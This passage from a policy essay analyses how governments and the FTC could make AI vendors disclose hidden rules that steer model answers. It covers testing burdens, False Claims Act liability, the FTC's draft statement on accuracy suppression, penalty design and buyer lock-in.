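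Testing would be a greater burden for small firms. Suppose a ten-person company sells a scheduling assistant whose prompt contains six conditional rules. Testing each rule on 200 questions, with the rule on and off, would produce 2,400 answers, which would take 40 hours to grade at a minute each. A large developer could easily absorb that work, but the small company might decide not to bid, leaving the agency more dependent on large suppliers.

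The company's rules are all in one prompt, so it could hand over the prompt. The agency may learn more from a few hundred words of actual instructions than from six completed forms. It could then require tests only for rules that change recommendations or withhold information. Agencies should also all accept the same form, because filling in a slightly different version for each customer could cost a small seller more than the tests.

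### Liability for a false form

A vendor that files a false form risks losing the contract, especially if the contract labels the disclosure requirements as material, as Vought's memo for OMB advises. The vendor could also be liable under the False Claims Act, which can make a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the US government owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim.

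In *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific statements about a service but omits violations of important requirements, leaving those statements as misleading half-truths. The case involved a clinic that had billed Medicaid, a public health program, for counseling, using codes for particular services and types of staff. According to the complaint, only one of the five professionals who had treated a teenage patient was properly licensed.

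The court's example of a half-truth was a seller who tells a buyer about two planned roads near a property but not about a third that might run through it. By listing two roads, the seller implied that no others mattered. Similarly, a vendor that lists five rules on a disclosure form and knowingly omits a sixth arguably implies that there is no sixth. A signed statement that the list is complete would make this much easier for the government to argue.

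The government would also have to show that the omission was material, meaning roughly that it could have influenced the decision to pay. The US Supreme Court called this standard demanding and held that how a contract labels a requirement is relevant but not decisive, so the wording OMB recommends can't guarantee a successful case. The government had argued that a health contractor required to use American-made staplers would break the law if it billed for its services without disclosing that it used foreign ones. The court rejected that broad reading. Omitting an instruction about goblins would probably be as trivial as the staplers, but omitting a rule that steered an agency's own purchases toward the vendor would be far more serious. An agency would have a stronger case if it could show that it had refused to pay other vendors over similar rules, and that the vendor knew this.

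The Act's definition of knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A vendor that canceled a test because it expected a bad result, then certified that it knew of no problem, could therefore be liable, while a developer that tested in good faith and missed something would not be. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim. A developer that gave a reseller a false form to pass on to an agency could be liable even without its own government contract, but one that refused to answer would have made no false statement.

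Cybersecurity cases show how the government might use the Act. The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes allegations that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, sold agencies products with security weaknesses between 2016 and 2023 and falsely represented that their software met recognized security standards. The allegations do not mention an actual break-in. Similarly, the government might have a case over a hidden rule without proof that the rule had spoiled a particular decision, as long as the vendor had made a material false statement.

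A former Illumina director started the case as a whistleblower and received $1.9 million of the settlement. The Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. These suits could matter more for hidden policies than for most frauds, because outside testers struggle to find such policies, but the engineers who wrote them already know about them. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), and the year's settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion.

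Exact answers make false statements easier to prove. In June 2026, LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 in a settlement over its compliance with security requirements. It had given itself a perfect score of 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* reports that a government assessment scored it at −170, on a scale that goes down to −203. If LOGZONE had written only that it took security seriously, the assessors would have had no score to compare with their own.

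In September, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over similar allegations, as Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* (2026) reports. None of these cases concerned an AI model's behavior. The Illumina and LOGZONE settlements resolved allegations without a finding of liability, so neither shows how a court would apply the materiality test to a hidden rule. The sums are also small for a frontier developer, though damages of three times the government's losses on a large contract could be much higher.

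### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

The False Claims Act protects government money, so it doesn't help private customers. Draft guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, could help consumers. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek public comment on the draft, which appeared on July 7 as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

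In the draft, the FTC argues that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answers their technology and resources allow. If a company secretly steers answers toward another goal, it may be deceiving its customers. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the company's reasons don't matter under this theory, whether it acted for profit, under public pressure or to comply with a state law. Mistakes caused by technical limits aren't deceptive in themselves, and the FTC doesn't object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

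A company can steer its AI's answers if it tells users clearly, but Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the company can't bury the disclosure in its terms of service or fine print. The further a practice departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be.

The original Fable 5 rule would fit this theory well. Anthropic deliberately made some answers worse, and users had no reason to expect it. Helping someone build a language model is neither illegal nor a cyberattack, so the exceptions the FTC describes wouldn't obviously apply. A paragraph in a long system card probably wouldn't count as prominent disclosure. Anthropic could reply that it expected the rule to affect very few customers, but the FTC says misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough.

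The draft is much weaker as a source of law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) describes a policy statement as the FTC's least binding tool and notes that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical. The exception involved a company that exaggerated its AI tool's ability to replace human customer service staff, a traditional kind of false advertising. The comment period closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC doesn't appear to have finalized or withdrawn it since.

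Critics also dispute the legal argument. Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC assumes the implied promise of accuracy instead of proving it. When the meaning of an implied claim isn't obvious, the FTC's policy on deception requires evidence that reasonable consumers understood the claim the way the FTC does. The FTC cites data suggesting that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people trust the answers, but not that they think companies have promised to pursue no goal besides accuracy. A survey could test directly whether people think this.

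Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the draft statement, arguing that it was vague, exceeded the agency's authority and raised free-speech problems. The draft's political purpose makes the vagueness worse. The FTC says Colorado's AI law may push companies to alter their models' answers, and argues that federal law overrides state laws that require deception. A vendor trying to avoid liability under that Colorado law would have to decide whether its adjustments were ordinary care or undisclosed steering. A disclosure rule that covered commercial favoritism as explicitly as ideology would be easier to defend as consumer protection.

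### Whether penalties would make vendors say less

Harsher penalties don't always produce more disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) modeled a seller who must pay damages if buyers discover that the seller withheld a known estimate of an asset's value. As damages or the chance of being caught rose, the seller disclosed less often, probably because the damages work like insurance. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller hid bad news will pay more for an asset the seller says nothing about, which makes silence more profitable.

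The result probably applies only partly to AI. An agency may never discover that a hidden rule influenced its answers, and money paid years later can't undo a bad decision, so an official has little reason to feel insured. Dye's seller can also say nothing, whereas an agency can reject an incomplete form before it awards the contract.

A simpler problem is that if a contract penalized false statements but accepted vague ones, vendors would soon submit only vague ones. After reading about LOGZONE, a cautious lawyer might advise a client never to put a number on a government form. The client would then write "the classifier may occasionally make mistakes", which could not turn out to be false, instead of "about 5% of flags are wrong", which could.

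The solution is to penalize vague answers more heavily than honest mistakes. An agency can reject an incomplete form, or give vague entries low scores, without accusing anyone of fraud. It can also let a vendor give a figure as a range and state the date and questions it is based on. If the vendor later finds an error and reports it within, say, 30 days, it should face no contractual penalty. The False Claims Act already allows this approach, because it applies only to knowing falsehoods and, as the Supreme Court reads it, doesn't punish ordinary breaches of contract.

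A vendor could abuse good-faith protection by filing a flattering figure, waiting for an auditor to ask about it, and then calling it a mistake. The protection should therefore end once the buyer or an auditor raises the issue. It should also cover only errors in the figures, not the omission of a rule the vendor wrote itself.

### Buyers that cannot walk away

All these remedies work only if the buyer is willing to use them. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and an agency that has built its work around one of these models may not be able to switch for months. If it discovers a hidden rule, it may complain but keep paying for the model.

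That would also weaken any later fraud case. In *Universal Health Services*, the court held that if the government pays a claim in full while knowing that the company violated a requirement, this is "very strong evidence" that the requirement wasn't material. A vendor might therefore escape liability because its customers couldn't leave and kept paying. The court gave somewhat less weight to regular payment of such claims, and only where the government had signaled no change in its position. An agency that has to keep using the model should therefore object in writing, demand a correction and, if the contract allows, withhold part of the payment. This may not save its case, but it would be better than paying every invoice without objecting.

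Smaller penalties are also more believable. A vendor may doubt that a hospital network will shut down a system its doctors use every day, but will expect the network to claim a refund it is owed. The refund could work like the warranty against breakdowns in Grossman's paper, which a seller can offer when buyers can't check quality directly but can see whether a product breaks down. If the seller refuses to offer a full warranty, buyers have reason to doubt the product.

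An AI vendor could similarly promise to refund three months' fees if an auditor finds a rule the vendor should have disclosed on the form, or to give a credit if accuracy on the buyer's private questions falls by more than five points after an update. Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product, but an AI system's score also depends on the questions, so a buyer could cause a drop by asking harder ones. To avoid that dispute, an independent auditor could hold the questions and keep their difficulty constant. If vendors refused to offer any such warranty, the agency would learn something about how confident they are in their own forms.

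The agency's bargaining power also depends on the task. Several models, including some with downloadable weights, may be good enough to summarize letters or search a policy manual, so the agency can insist on a complete form. Only one or two models may be suitable for difficult security work, and the agency may then have to accept a form with gaps. Keeping a second model approved and tested would cost money even if the agency never used it, but it would make the agency's threat to switch vendors more credible.

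Having few suppliers could also help buyers. If four developers compete for a government-wide agreement and one completes the form, the other three have to explain the blanks in theirs to the same officials. This is close to the situation in which unraveling works, but it requires that a supplier can win business by completing the form. If the agency would buy the strongest model whatever its developer disclosed, that developer has no reason to fill in the form.
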